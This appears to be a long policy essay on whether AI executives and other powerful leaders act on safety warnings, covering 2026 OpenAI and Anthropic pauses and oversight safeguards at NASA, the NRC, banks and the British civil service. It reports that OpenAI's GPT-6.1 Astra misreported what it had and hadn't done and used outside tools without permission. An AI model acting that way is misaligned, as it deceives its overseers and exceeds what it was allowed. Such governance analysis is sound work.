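Staff may have had more influence through their ability to leave. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*) that more researchers would have left if there had been no pause. The head of safety systems and several other senior people had recently left, though not necessarily in protest. Researchers who are hard to replace have some structural power over a company's chief executive, and the pause may partly reflect that.

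Altman gave a different reason, telling the journalist Alex Heath that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", meaning they did not always act as their developers intended. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that OpenAI was reacting partly to the attack and the models' abilities, but perhaps mainly to this misalignment.

### The release that OpenAI cancelled

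OpenAI planned to release an improved model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, Wall Street Journal, 28 September 2026) reported that the company had cancelled the release because of concerns its researchers raised during internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor at telling users honestly what it had and hadn't done, and at asking permission before going ahead with tasks. She said it sometimes used outside tools without permission when this might be unsafe.

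This is the clearest case of uptake at an AI company. Researchers warned about specific faults, test results supported them, and the company gave up a launch that was days or weeks away. Jain explained the decision in public, but it isn't clear from her explanation whether she, Altman or a committee made it. The case therefore shows that OpenAI heeded the warnings, but is weaker evidence of whether its most powerful person did.

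After releasing a ChatGPT update that flattered users, OpenAI promised to act on testers' unease even when the numbers look good. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra does not show whether OpenAI would keep that promise, because Astra's numbers were bad.

OpenAI probably lost less by cancelling than it might seem, because it was already selling GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. An assistant that misreports its work and exceeds its instructions is also a worse product, so a company that cared only about its customers might have held it back too.

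Outside experts mostly welcomed the decision but did not want to depend on the company's goodwill. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford University called it great news but said outsiders needed a way to find out how companies make such choices. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, and found it peculiar that anyone would debate releasing it. He added that the published information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm. Without knowing that likelihood, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI was being unusually careful or only avoiding an obvious mistake.

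### Anthropic's measures in November

In August, a few days before OpenAI described its own pause, Anthropic said that the safeguards in a 186-page report made a pause unnecessary for its most capable models. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to better protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft.

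Amodei announced other measures in the same essay. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect harmful requests. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company had also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment. As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more capable.

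Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident, or credible concern that one had occurred, prompted the pretraining delay, and that the company had acted "proactively". If so, the delay may not be uptake of a warning at all. Anthropic staff were certainly worried, and Mills reported their fears on 24 November. Her article can't have caused the delay, because an Anthropic spokesperson had already mentioned it to her by then, but the internal debates she described might have.

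Staff at Anthropic can take a specific warning directly to Amodei. According to Bloomberg Businessweek, he received a message in February 2025 that senior members of the safety team feared that a model days from release could help someone make biological weapons unless it had the right safeguards. No comparable message about the November delay has become public.

The pause on releases looks more like a response to evidence. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found its classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require, which suggests that the classifiers had been tested.

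Amodei's power does not explain why Anthropic delayed training in November after rejecting a pause in August. He was chief executive in both months and, if anything, answered to more people by the end of November, because the company had sold shares to the public. Anthropic's models had become more capable in the meantime, and OpenAI had slowed down, so Anthropic had less to lose by doing the same.

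### What the delays cost

A delay can be expensive for a company without slowing dangerous AI much. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the group's model, Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which the group thought was slightly too low. The effect is small partly because Anthropic is continuing the rest of its research during the delay.

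Though it sounds more modest, the 14-day wait could matter more than the one-time pretraining delay because it would apply to successive models, so its effects could add up. Lifland estimated that if Anthropic kept up the wait throughout the period of fastest progress, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. But Anthropic has adopted the wait only as an experiment.

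These estimates measure lost time, but Anthropic's stated aim was to make the next model safer. If six weeks of work prevented a theft of the weights, the delay would be worth far more than two or three days of slower progress. The estimates are stronger evidence against the idea that Anthropic has substantially slowed the field than against the value of the delay.

The burden of OpenAI's measures was more visible. OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, and it described "great cost and delays to frontier research". According to Forkast, its head of alignment, Mia Glaese, said in mid-August that the company was "very far from everything running back to normal". These statements don't show how much revenue or market share OpenAI lost, which an executive reluctant to take similar measures would want to know.

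### Publicity and profit

Some critics doubt that safety was the real motive. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted in June that Amodei's proposals for regulation would revive accusations of marketing and of trying to lock in Anthropic's dominance. After the November delay, a reader commenting on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and be moving to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick.

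Outsiders can't rule out the first reader's suspicion, but a false claim would be risky for a newly listed company. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei announced the delay 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, following a sale that raised $81bn. Investors in that sale had already paid, so the announcement can't have been meant to attract them. The money may also have made a delay easier to afford.

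Commercial motives could have contributed in less cynical ways. A rival with stolen weights would have Anthropic's most valuable asset, so better security protects Anthropic's profits as well as the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judged that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no choice.

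A commenter on the forum post *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now* called OpenAI's August pause an excuse for disappointing finances, but gave no evidence. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, noted that OpenAI was so short of computing power in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. That shortage came from heavy use of Astra after its release, so it can't explain a pause in August.

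The researchers' concerns and the test results explain OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra more simply than a desire for publicity does, even if the company welcomed the attention. Beaumont (2026) noted in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the cancellation became public a day before AI executives were due to meet Trump, which would have suited a company that wanted to look responsible. But Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed the news only after the Wall Street Journal had published it.

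### Does firm control make caution easier?

The strongest argument that concentrated power helps is that a leader with secure control can survive an unpopular delay. Such a leader can also stop work the same day a warning arrives, while a divided board may not reach a decision before the launch.

In the earlier example, a delay costs the company $50m and is worthwhile if the chance of a $2bn accident exceeds 2.5%. Suppose the chief executive would give up $100m of the company's money to keep the job, and ordering a delay raises the chance of dismissal by 40 percentage points. To the executive, the delay now costs $90m, and the threshold rises to 4.5%. A leader whom nobody can dismiss would order a delay after the 3.9% warning, but this executive would not. Even if an accident were certain to end the executive's career, the threshold would fall only to 4.3%.

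Firm control of a company makes an executive more cautious if the board mainly punishes missed launches, but less cautious if it mainly punishes disasters. Suppose the company would bear only $200m of the damage from an accident, a delay would raise the executive's chance of dismissal by only ten percentage points, and an accident would still end the executive's career. An executive who could be dismissed would then delay if the chance of an accident was above 20%, while one whose job was secure would delay only if it was above 25%.

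The 2026 cases offer little support for the argument, because Altman and Amodei accepted delays without secure control of their companies. Heath (2026), in *Will Anthropic slow down?*, suggested that the market would have reacted strongly if a listed company had done what OpenAI did in August. That is a reason to think outside shareholders discourage caution, but Anthropic announced its delay soon after listing.

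A leader's tight control of a company may help more in bargaining with rivals. Altman told staff in September that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, Siddiqui reported. Rivals have more reason to trust such an offer from someone who can commit the whole company to it.

But firm control also lets a leader act on a flattering belief that their company is safer than its rivals. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post used rough figures to defend Anthropic's refusal to stop unilaterally. The reader supposed that AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic develops it quickly, and 60% if a rival does. If Anthropic has an even chance of getting there first, carrying on gives a 70% chance of a good outcome, and stopping gives 60%. This advantage depends entirely on the assumption that Anthropic is safer. An overconfident leader would be especially likely to make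 that assumption, and few colleagues could challenge it if the leader had firm control.

The argument also groups together the power to stop and the power to go ahead. Only the power to stop helps with caution, and a company could give it to several people without letting any one of them approve a release alone.

### Why these decisions went differently

Three features might explain why companies held back in these cases but not in the six described earlier: a limit set in advance, a measured result rather than someone's judgement, and a recent public failure.

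| Decision to hold back | Limit set in advance? | Measured result? | Known warning from staff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pause | No | Unclear | Emails about monitoring, months earlier |
| OpenAI's restrictions on Astra | Yes | Yes | Test results and expert assessments |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | No, a new and higher standard | No | General worries only |
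| Anthropic's pause on releases | Unclear | Apparently | No |

Astra is the only case where a limit set in advance clearly mattered. Measured results look more important, because they seem to have led to three of these five decisions. In the six earlier cases, staff relied mainly on their judgement or objected to the process. An executive can dismiss a tester's unease more easily than a score that has fallen since the last model.

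With 11 decisions, this pattern could still be due to chance. If measured results made no difference, all three cases with measured results would fall among the five decisions to hold back about 6% of the time. Google's reviewers had found that Bard gave dangerous answers, and counting that as a measured result would raise the probability of a pattern at least this strong to about 20%. Both calculations treat the decisions as independent, although two companies made all five decisions to hold back within about five months.

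The effect of the third feature, timing, cannot be isolated. All five decisions came after the Hugging Face attack, and all six earlier disputes began before it. The attack may have made executives take warnings more seriously, but models were also becoming much more capable, so the later warnings may have deserved more weight.

Most of the overridden warnings became public through leaks and a lawsuit, while the companies announced or confirmed all five decisions to hold back. Companies have good reason to publicise their restraint, so these five may be most of the decisions of this kind, while the six overridden warnings may be a small fraction of all those overridden.

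## Safeguards tested in other fields

AI companies have had formal rules for handling safety warnings for only a few years. Governments, engineers, nuclear regulators and banks have tried for much longer to make powerful people act on warnings, and auditors and researchers have studied some of their methods. Most address only one or two of four problems: leaders give good warnings too little weight, staff keep quiet, leaders gain by ignoring warnings, and the warnings are too weak to deserve action.

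### Overriding advice in writing

Under mandatory consultation, a decision-maker must hear from a named expert or body before deciding. The British government goes further and requires ministers to put it in writing when they overrule an official's objection to spending.

The most senior civil servant in each department, usually called the permanent secretary, is also its accounting officer and answers personally to Parliament for how the department uses public money. The accounting officer checks major proposals against four tests: regularity (the department has the legal power and the budget), propriety (the spending meets Parliament's standards), value for money and feasibility. According to the government's page on *Ministerial Directions*, an officer who finds a problem should try to resolve it with the minister. If the minister still wants to go ahead, the officer asks for a formal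 written order, called a ministerial direction. The officer then carries out the policy, but the minister becomes responsible for the spending. Since 2011, the government has normally published these orders.

The procedure gives officials an accepted way to object, so fewer of them should stay silent. It also changes ministers' incentives, because a minister who has signed a direction can't later blame officials or claim not to have known. In the earlier example, a company that would bear only $1bn of the damage from a $2bn accident releases its model unless the chance of an accident is above 5%. If a signed override added $500m to the damages the company must pay after an accident, the threshold would fall to 3.3%, and the company would delay after the 3.9% warning.

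Officials rarely ask for directions on the largest projects. The National Audit Office's *Accountability to Parliament for taxpayers' money* (2016) counted 62 directions between 1990 and 2015. About half concerned less than £20m, while the average project in the government's major projects portfolio was worth £2.6bn. No accounting officer sought a direction for FiReControl, which wasted at least £469m on a failed plan to merge fire service control rooms, or for an £11.4bn NHS computer programme that the government later dismantled. The Institute for Government, a think tank, noted in 2013 that the government's own reviewers had rated 31 of its 191 major projects poorly, yet no official had asked for a direction since the 2010 election.

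Officials' fear for their careers seems to be one reason. The National Audit Office found that officials thought standing up to ministers would damage their prospects, and that ministers had gained more influence over senior appointments. A former head of the civil service, Lord Butler, said that in his time asking for a direction was "almost like the nuclear weapon". By contrast, finance chiefs in British local government have a legal duty to publicly report unlawful or unaffordable spending. A duty may be easier to use than a right, since a manager can hardly accuse someone of disloyalty for doing what the law requires.

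The number of directions does not show how often the procedure works, because every direction follows a warning that failed to change the minister's mind. Durrant (2021) wrote in *The increase in ministerial directions should not become a habit* that ministers normally choose another option when officials warn them about a policy. The threat of a direction may cause some of those changes. But the Treasury told the National Audit Office that it did not record cases in which officials raised concerns but did not ask for a direction, so nobody knows how many there were.

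Some overrides also turn out well. In 2008, the chancellor, Alistair Darling, directed the Treasury to protect British savers in Landsbanki, a failed Icelandic bank. The government paid out £4.5bn and had recovered £4.6bn by January 2016. The best-known override that went badly came in June 2015, when a minister directed officials, against their advice, to give £3m to Kids Company, a charity for young people. The charity closed shortly afterwards, having received £42m in government grants over 15 years. Officials had worried about its finances for more than a decade but had never before asked for a ministerial direction.

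The case of the Pergau Dam in Malaysia shows why a powerful person may override advice without disputing it. In 1991, the head of Britain's aid agency told the foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, that the dam was no longer the most cost-effective way to help local people. Slack (2012) quotes Hurd's recollection that Margaret Thatcher, as prime minister, had formally committed Britain to the project in 1988. Hurd approved the money, and in 1994 the High Court ruled his decision unlawful. He had reason to keep a prime minister's promise even if he fully accepted the advice, so his decision can be explained without overconfidence.

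Written reasons can also become a formality. In February 2026, the prime minister, Keir Starmer, directed the Cabinet Office to pay a settlement whose value for money was uncertain. In *Letter from the Prime Minister to Cat Little*, Starmer (2026) justified the direction in one sentence, saying he was "satisfied that the public interest is met". Ministers issued 19 directions in 2020, mostly because of the pandemic, compared with an average of fewer than three a year over the previous decade. Durrant warned that with so many, Parliament and the press might examine each one less closely.

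The government has since made written assessments more routine. The National Audit Office's *Accounting Officer assessments* (2022) explains that accounting officers assess major programmes and that departments publish summaries unless the matter is too sensitive. Because officials have to assess every major programme, a critical assessment does not single out a minister. However, the published summaries are less detailed than the assessments, so they could make a serious doubt look mild to Parliament.

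### NASA's separate chain of command

An independent veto is the authority to stop a decision, held by someone outside the decision-maker's chain of command. After the Columbia accident, NASA gave its engineering, safety and medical staff something close to such a veto. NASA (2013) traces this "technical authority" and the agency's protection for dissenting opinions to the accident board's findings.

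Programme managers at NASA are responsible for completing missions on time and within budget. Technical authorities are responsible for engineering standards, safety and the crew's health, and report to the NASA Administrator through a separate chain of command. Programme managers must follow a technical authority's instructions about its own requirements. A manager who disagrees can ask for a review at the next level up, according to NASA's *Waiver FAQs*. The dispute can then rise through both chains until someone resolves it.

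Individual employees can also start this process. NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023) defines a formal dissent as a substantive disagreement with a decision that is important enough to need timely review by higher management. The dissenter documents the objection, and the technical authorities help escalate it, as far as the Administrator if necessary.

This arrangement is a sensible response to what went wrong with Columbia. A technical authority has less reason than a programme manager to protect the schedule, so the procedure should weaken the influence of incentives. It also gives a worried engineer somewhere to raise concerns other than a meeting full of managers.

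But the two chains meet at the Administrator, the most powerful person at NASA, so the veto can bind a programme manager but is only advice to the Administrator. In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because more foam might break off the fuel tank. The Administrator, Michael Griffin, approved the launch anyway, reasoning that the crew could shelter in the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. Giving a specific answer to the objection was better than ignoring it. The flight went well, but one safe flight is little evidence that Griffin was right.

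The shuttle's later safety record is also weak evidence about the reforms. NASA lost two shuttles in the 113 flights through the Columbia accident and none in the 22 that followed. If the risk had stayed the same, the chance of 22 flights without a loss would have been about two in three. NASA also redesigned the fuel tank, inspected shuttles in orbit and planned rescue missions, any of which could have made the flights safer.

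NASA has reviewed how the system operates, which is different from measuring whether it prevents accidents. An internal review, NASA's *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive* (2018), considered the system's scope and funding and how to improve the dissent process. Funding matters because a programme manager who pays for the safety staff has power over them. Afterwards, NASA's *Technical Authority BSA Implementation Plan Decision Memo* (2018) called for managers to identify a minimum core of independently funded staff, clarify who does what and explain the route for escalating dissent. The call to explain that route suggests that not everyone understood it, more than ten years after the reforms began.

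A veto can also block good decisions. The company in the earlier example would have ten accidents in 1,000 releases, costing $20bn. If colleagues blame the person with the veto for every accident and never for a late launch, that person has good reason to block all 1,000 releases, which would cost $50bn. NASA's appeals reduce this danger because a higher official can overrule an unreasonable objection. But they also weaken the veto against an unreasonable leader, and probably no organisation can avoid this trade-off completely.

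### A channel for dissent at the nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees the safety of nuclear power plants, has one of the oldest channels for technical staff to escalate concerns. According to NRC records, it began in about 1976, apparently after some employees aired technical concerns in public.

Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) have two formal ways to disagree. They can use the "non-concurrence" process before managers make a final decision, and they can file a "differing professional opinion" to bring their views on agency decisions to the highest levels of management (NRC, 2014). An employee who files a differing professional opinion explains in writing what is wrong with the agency's position and what could happen if nothing changes. A small panel, including a member from a list the employee proposes, then examines the technical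 arguments. A senior manager decides what to do after reading the panel's report, and the employee can appeal.

The procedure is mainly meant to keep people from staying silent, but it may also help with weak warnings. The panel can ask for better evidence, and managers have less reason to dismiss an objection as one person's obsession when they see that independent colleagues share it.

Staff surveys suggest that many employees of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) are afraid to use its formal dissent processes. *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, cites surveys in which only 15% of the workforce would be willing to raise a safety concern through a differing professional opinion, and 53% thought their co-workers would not use non-concurrence. The same group's *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*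 reports 2015 figures in which 68% of staff felt able to raise any concern without fear of retaliation. One in five had heard of someone getting a negative reaction in the previous year for raising a differing view about the agency's work.

The Union of Concerned Scientists is a campaign group that often criticises the NRC, but the agency's own watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, found a similar problem. Its 2000 audit noted that reviews in 1987, 1989 and 1994 had all found that fear of reprisals kept staff opinion of the procedure from improving. A survey about 15 years later found that employees were still worried about negative consequences, so having the procedure for decades has evidently not been enough to make staff trust it.

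These surveys don't show how many people the agency punished. Utility Dive reported that in a 2016 survey of people who had used the procedure, every respondent felt that managers had excluded them from work and passed them over for promotion. But the Union of Concerned Scientists pointed out that the results could come from a single person. The 15% figure is also ambiguous, because some of the other 85% may have preferred to talk to their manager. If informal conversations work, a low number of formal complaints is a good sign.

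Whether the procedure changes decisions matters more, and there is little public evidence that it does. POGO's *Stifling Dissent*, a watchdog group's 2020 review of dissent channels across the US government, found few public cases in which using one led officials to change or seriously reconsider a policy. Outsiders would have trouble finding quiet successes, since a manager who accepts an objection early may simply correct the document. Still, the procedure has existed since the 1970s, and there should be better evidence by now if it often changed major decisions.

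Channels of this kind also take time. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) argues that the agency must hear differing views "without consuming disproportionate resources", and should match its response to how much the issue matters for safety. This is reasonable because a three-month review of every minor disagreement would discourage managers from taking any of them seriously. But the channel loses much of its value if the manager whose decision is in dispute also decides which disagreements are minor.

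### Giving the risk officer more power

A bank's chief risk officer monitors risk across the whole bank. Loan officers and traders usually earn more when they do more business, and the losses may come years later, so the bank needs someone who does not benefit from each deal. The risk officer can counter these incentives only if other executives listen. Banks can encourage this by giving the officer high rank and pay, and by having a board committee that takes an interest.

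Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, tested whether stronger risk controls make banks safer. They built a risk-management index from hand-collected data on the largest listed US bank holding companies (companies that own banks). A company scored higher if it had a chief risk officer, if that officer was a senior executive and among the five best paid, and if the officer's pay was closer to the chief executive's. It also scored higher if the board's risk committee met often and included an independent director with banking experience.

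They compared the index with several outcomes, including tail risk, which is the average loss on a company's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year, about 12 days. Companies with a higher index before the financial crisis had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better returns during it. Between 1995 and 2010, a higher index in one year was also associated with lower tail risk in the next.

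This is the evidence on these safeguards that bears most directly on the question about powerful leaders, because it covers real losses at companies whose leaders had structural power. The index also partly measures how power was divided between the adviser and the person advised, since it includes the risk officer's pay relative to the chief executive's.

The main objection is that a cautious board might both hire an influential risk officer and avoid dangerous loans, in which case the loans would have been safer whoever held the job. Ellul and Yerramilli used statistical methods to allow for this. Relating one year's index to the next year's risk helps rule out the possibility that losses changed the index, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that the board was cautious in both years.

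Rules that regulators impose on every company should provide a better test, because companies have less choice about adopting them. *Risk governance* studied US bank holding companies after regulators raised their expectations of how boards oversee risk. Companies whose boards adopted formal practices for deciding how much risk to accept performed significantly better. This makes it more plausible that strong oversight helps, but adoption still varied, and better-run companies may have complied sooner or more fully.

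Neither study observed the warnings. A risk officer might have persuaded the chief executive to abandon a bad loan, or loan officers might have stopped proposing such loans because they expected a refusal. Either would reduce losses, but only the first would count as the chief executive's uptake of a warning.

### Assigned and sincere critics

An organisation that can't count on anyone to object to a plan can assign someone to do it. This person, called a devil's advocate, attacks the plan's assumptions and presents the case against it, and the group then has to answer the objections or revise the plan. The aim is to reduce overconfidence and stop groups from agreeing too early. Similarly, a red team is a group assigned to find faults in a plan or system before anyone uses it.

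Experiments suggest that assigned critics help. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) summarise a 1990 meta-analysis of earlier experiments by Charles Schwenk, a management researcher, which found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who were not. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, report that past research favoured both devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry, in which people argue for a rival plan. Groups that used either method did better than groups that only received an expert's recommendation.

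The psychologist Charlan Nemeth argues that assigned dissent is much less useful than sincere dissent. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of her experiments. Participants discussed a compensation case with people whose messages the researchers had written in advance. Each participant favoured a low award and learned that two others agreed. In some groups another member argued for a high award, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were the same in both cases. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case, and those who had faced the devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons for their original view.

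Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, measured the number and quality of the solutions people produced. Sincere dissent worked better than three versions of devil's advocacy. The group knew that the advocate privately agreed with the assigned position in one version, knew that the advocate disagreed with it in another, and did not know the advocate's view in the third. Nemeth's explanation, in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

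Schwenk's and Nemeth's findings are compatible, because an assigned critic can be better than no critic and worse than a sincere one. Executives also have a good reason to give an assigned objection less weight. A critic whose job is to object to every launch will object to safe and dangerous launches alike, so the objection has a likelihood ratio of 1. If the chance of an accident was 1% before the objection, it is still 1% afterward, and an executive should judge only the critic's arguments. An objection from an engineer who usually approves launches is informative even before the engineer explains it.

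Critics' sincerity matters less when they can demonstrate the fault. If a red team breaks into a computer system, it has shown that the system is vulnerable, whether or not its members expected to succeed.

Israel's military intelligence service has the best-known permanent devil's advocate, a small unit set up after the surprise attack of 1973 to challenge the accepted view. In the three weeks before Hamas attacked on 7 October 2023, the unit's head warned four times that Hamas could soon start a confrontation, according to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. Two of the warnings went to all the senior decision-makers in the army and the government, who did not prepare for a major attack.

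The unit's warnings evidently got past the intelligence service's managers, so silence does not explain this failure. The military's later inquiry found a widespread belief that Hamas was too frightened to launch a large invasion. The Jerusalem Post reports that people throughout the army, the security services and the government dismissed contrary evidence or reinterpreted it to fit this belief. This looks like large-scale advice discounting, though both junior analysts and senior officials seem to have done it.

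The warnings may also have been too weak. A coming "confrontation" could mean rocket fire, which Israel had faced many times and which requires much less preparation than an invasion by thousands of fighters. The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later* cites a former head of the unit as saying that a strategic warning must draw on many sources of intelligence rather than a few selected reports. The article adds that staff had passed on individual reports without fitting them into a wider picture, and that the hierarchy encouraged officers to suppress dissent from women and junior personnel.

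This failure shows that even a permanent critic with direct access to a country's leaders may not change their minds. The leaders in this case knew that the unit's job was to disagree. But one failure can't show that the unit is useless, since nobody has counted how often it has corrected a mistaken forecast.

### Having to explain a decision

Several of these procedures rely on accountability, meaning that decision-makers expect to justify themselves to someone. This can improve judgement, but only in certain conditions. In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed many studies and concluded that accountability can reduce biases, leave them unchanged or make them worse.

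People are most likely to think carefully and self-critically if they learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience is reasonably well informed, wants an accurate answer, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares more about how people reach a decision than about the result. If people know the audience's views, they tend to adopt them. If they have already committed themselves, they tend to look for better defences of what they have done.

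These conditions are hard to meet for a chief executive. An executive who announces a launch date and then has to explain the decision to investors who want the launch is already committed and knows what they want to hear. That kind of accountability could make the executive less willing to listen to a warning. It would be better to tell the executive before testing begins that independent experts will ask, whether or not an accident happens, how the safety team's estimate affected the decision.

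Ministerial directions meet some of the conditions. The parliamentary committee that examines them is well informed and has a clear right to ask questions. But a minister usually signs a direction after choosing a policy and perhaps promising it to voters, so the written reasons are more likely to defend the choice than to improve it. The embarrassment of issuing a direction may still make the minister reconsider.

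Working managers may respond to accountability differently from students in a laboratory. Brown (1999), in *Do the Right Thing*, asked staff from several advertising agencies to take part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Making them accountable could lead them to favour information acceptable to the people they felt answerable to, and did not always lead them to emphasise the most accurate information. Hall (2015) lists other harmful effects that researchers have linked to accountability, including wasted resources and flawed staff evaluations. So adding another committee to question an executive may do harm if everyone knows what the committee wants.

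### Which effects researchers have measured

| Safeguard | Main problems it addresses | Evidence | Measured effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministerial directions | Silence and incentives | Counts of directions and audits of failed projects | No |
| NASA's technical authority | Silence and incentives | Internal reviews | No |
| Differing professional opinions | Silence and weak warnings | Staff surveys and audits | On staff attitudes only |
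| Chief risk officers | Incentives and discounting | Comparisons of US banks | Lower losses, but the cause is uncertain |
| Devil's advocates | Discounting and overconfidence | Experiments | Better judgements than with no critic |
| Accountability for how one decides | Discounting | Mostly experiments | Better judgement in the right conditions |

The strongest causal evidence concerns assigned critics and accountability, because researchers could randomly decide who faced them. But few of the people in those experiments had much power, and none could dismiss the critic. The bank studies concern powerful people and large losses, but they are weaker causal evidence because researchers could not choose which banks had strong risk officers.

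Directions, technical authority and dissent channels are plausible safeguards because each responds to a failure that auditors or accident investigators had documented, but no evaluation compares how often leaders heeded warnings with and without them. The low use of directions and the fear at the NRC are evidence that a right to object does little for people whose careers depend on the person they would be objecting to. The designs may still be sound, since an official with secure employment and a legal duty to report might use the same procedure much more often.

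The gap is greatest for the most powerful people. A bank's chief executive can often replace the risk officer, NASA's Administrator can overrule both chains of command, and a minister can quickly sign a direction. A government could learn more by requiring written assessments in some departments a year before others, in random order, and recording every serious objection and how the minister responded. Those records would include the warnings that ministers heeded as well as those they overrode.

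## Safeguards in AI companies and AI law

A British minister can overrule an official's objection to spending, but only by signing an order that the government normally publishes. AI companies and lawmakers have adopted some similar safeguards. A useful way to compare them is by whether the most powerful person in the company could set a warning aside alone, in secret and without giving reasons.

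### How a finding reaches OpenAI's chief executive

Suppose a red team at OpenAI finds that a new model can break into a well-defended network. Under the company's April 2025 framework, staff compile the test results, along with any observations that affect how to interpret them, into a Capabilities Report. They send it to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, which can decide whether the model has crossed a danger threshold or ask for deeper study. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also reads a report on the planned safeguards. It then recommends release or stronger protection, or asks for more tests.

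Under OpenAI's framework, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The chief executive can also choose the safety advisory group's members and chair, and can decide without consulting the group. The framework states that the group cannot "filibuster". Members serve one-year terms, so one who objects too often may not be reappointed.

Overruling the group in secret would be harder, because OpenAI promises to document the group's decision and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. The company also promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, though it may redact parts. But the framework does not require the chief executive to answer the group's objections, or the group to record a member's dissent. The chair makes any final decision the group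 needs, so the chief executive could receive a single confident recommendation without learning that the group was narrowly split.

The main check on OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is the board's Safety and Security Committee. Altman was one of the committee's leaders when the board created it in May 2024, CIO Dive reported. It later became an independent committee chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices*. The committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse those decisions.

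*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this, saying that research leaders for each type of risk now report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times and OpenAI agree that senior staff in existing teams took over areas such as biology and hacking. Specialists may judge their own subject better this way, but the arrangement relies more heavily on one executive to notice dangers that span several subjects.

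### When a board can't use its authority

The board's right to reverse a release is useful only to the extent that the board can enforce it. On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. They had the legal authority, and no shareholder could outvote them. But more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and three of those four directors left the board.

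The directors could dismiss the chief executive but could not make staff work for a new one. They had given employees few specific reasons for the dismissal, which made it harder to win their support. Many employees also expected to sell shares in a deal that the dismissal put at risk. Structural power in the company therefore depended on control of the staff and the money as well as on votes.

The crisis is weaker evidence about safety warnings, because a law firm's later review concluded that product safety concerns had not caused the dismissal. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she is right, the board had trouble seeing the decisions it was supposed to oversee, which seriously weakens any right to reverse them.

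A month after the crisis, OpenAI published its first framework, which gave the new board the right to reverse release decisions, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Edge Singapore. Postponing one launch is much less drastic than dismissing a popular leader, and few employees would resign over it. But if a chief executive refused to cooperate, the board's last resort would still be dismissal. When the previous board tried that, most employees threatened to resign and the chief executive was reinstated within days.

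### OpenAI's interpretation of its own rule

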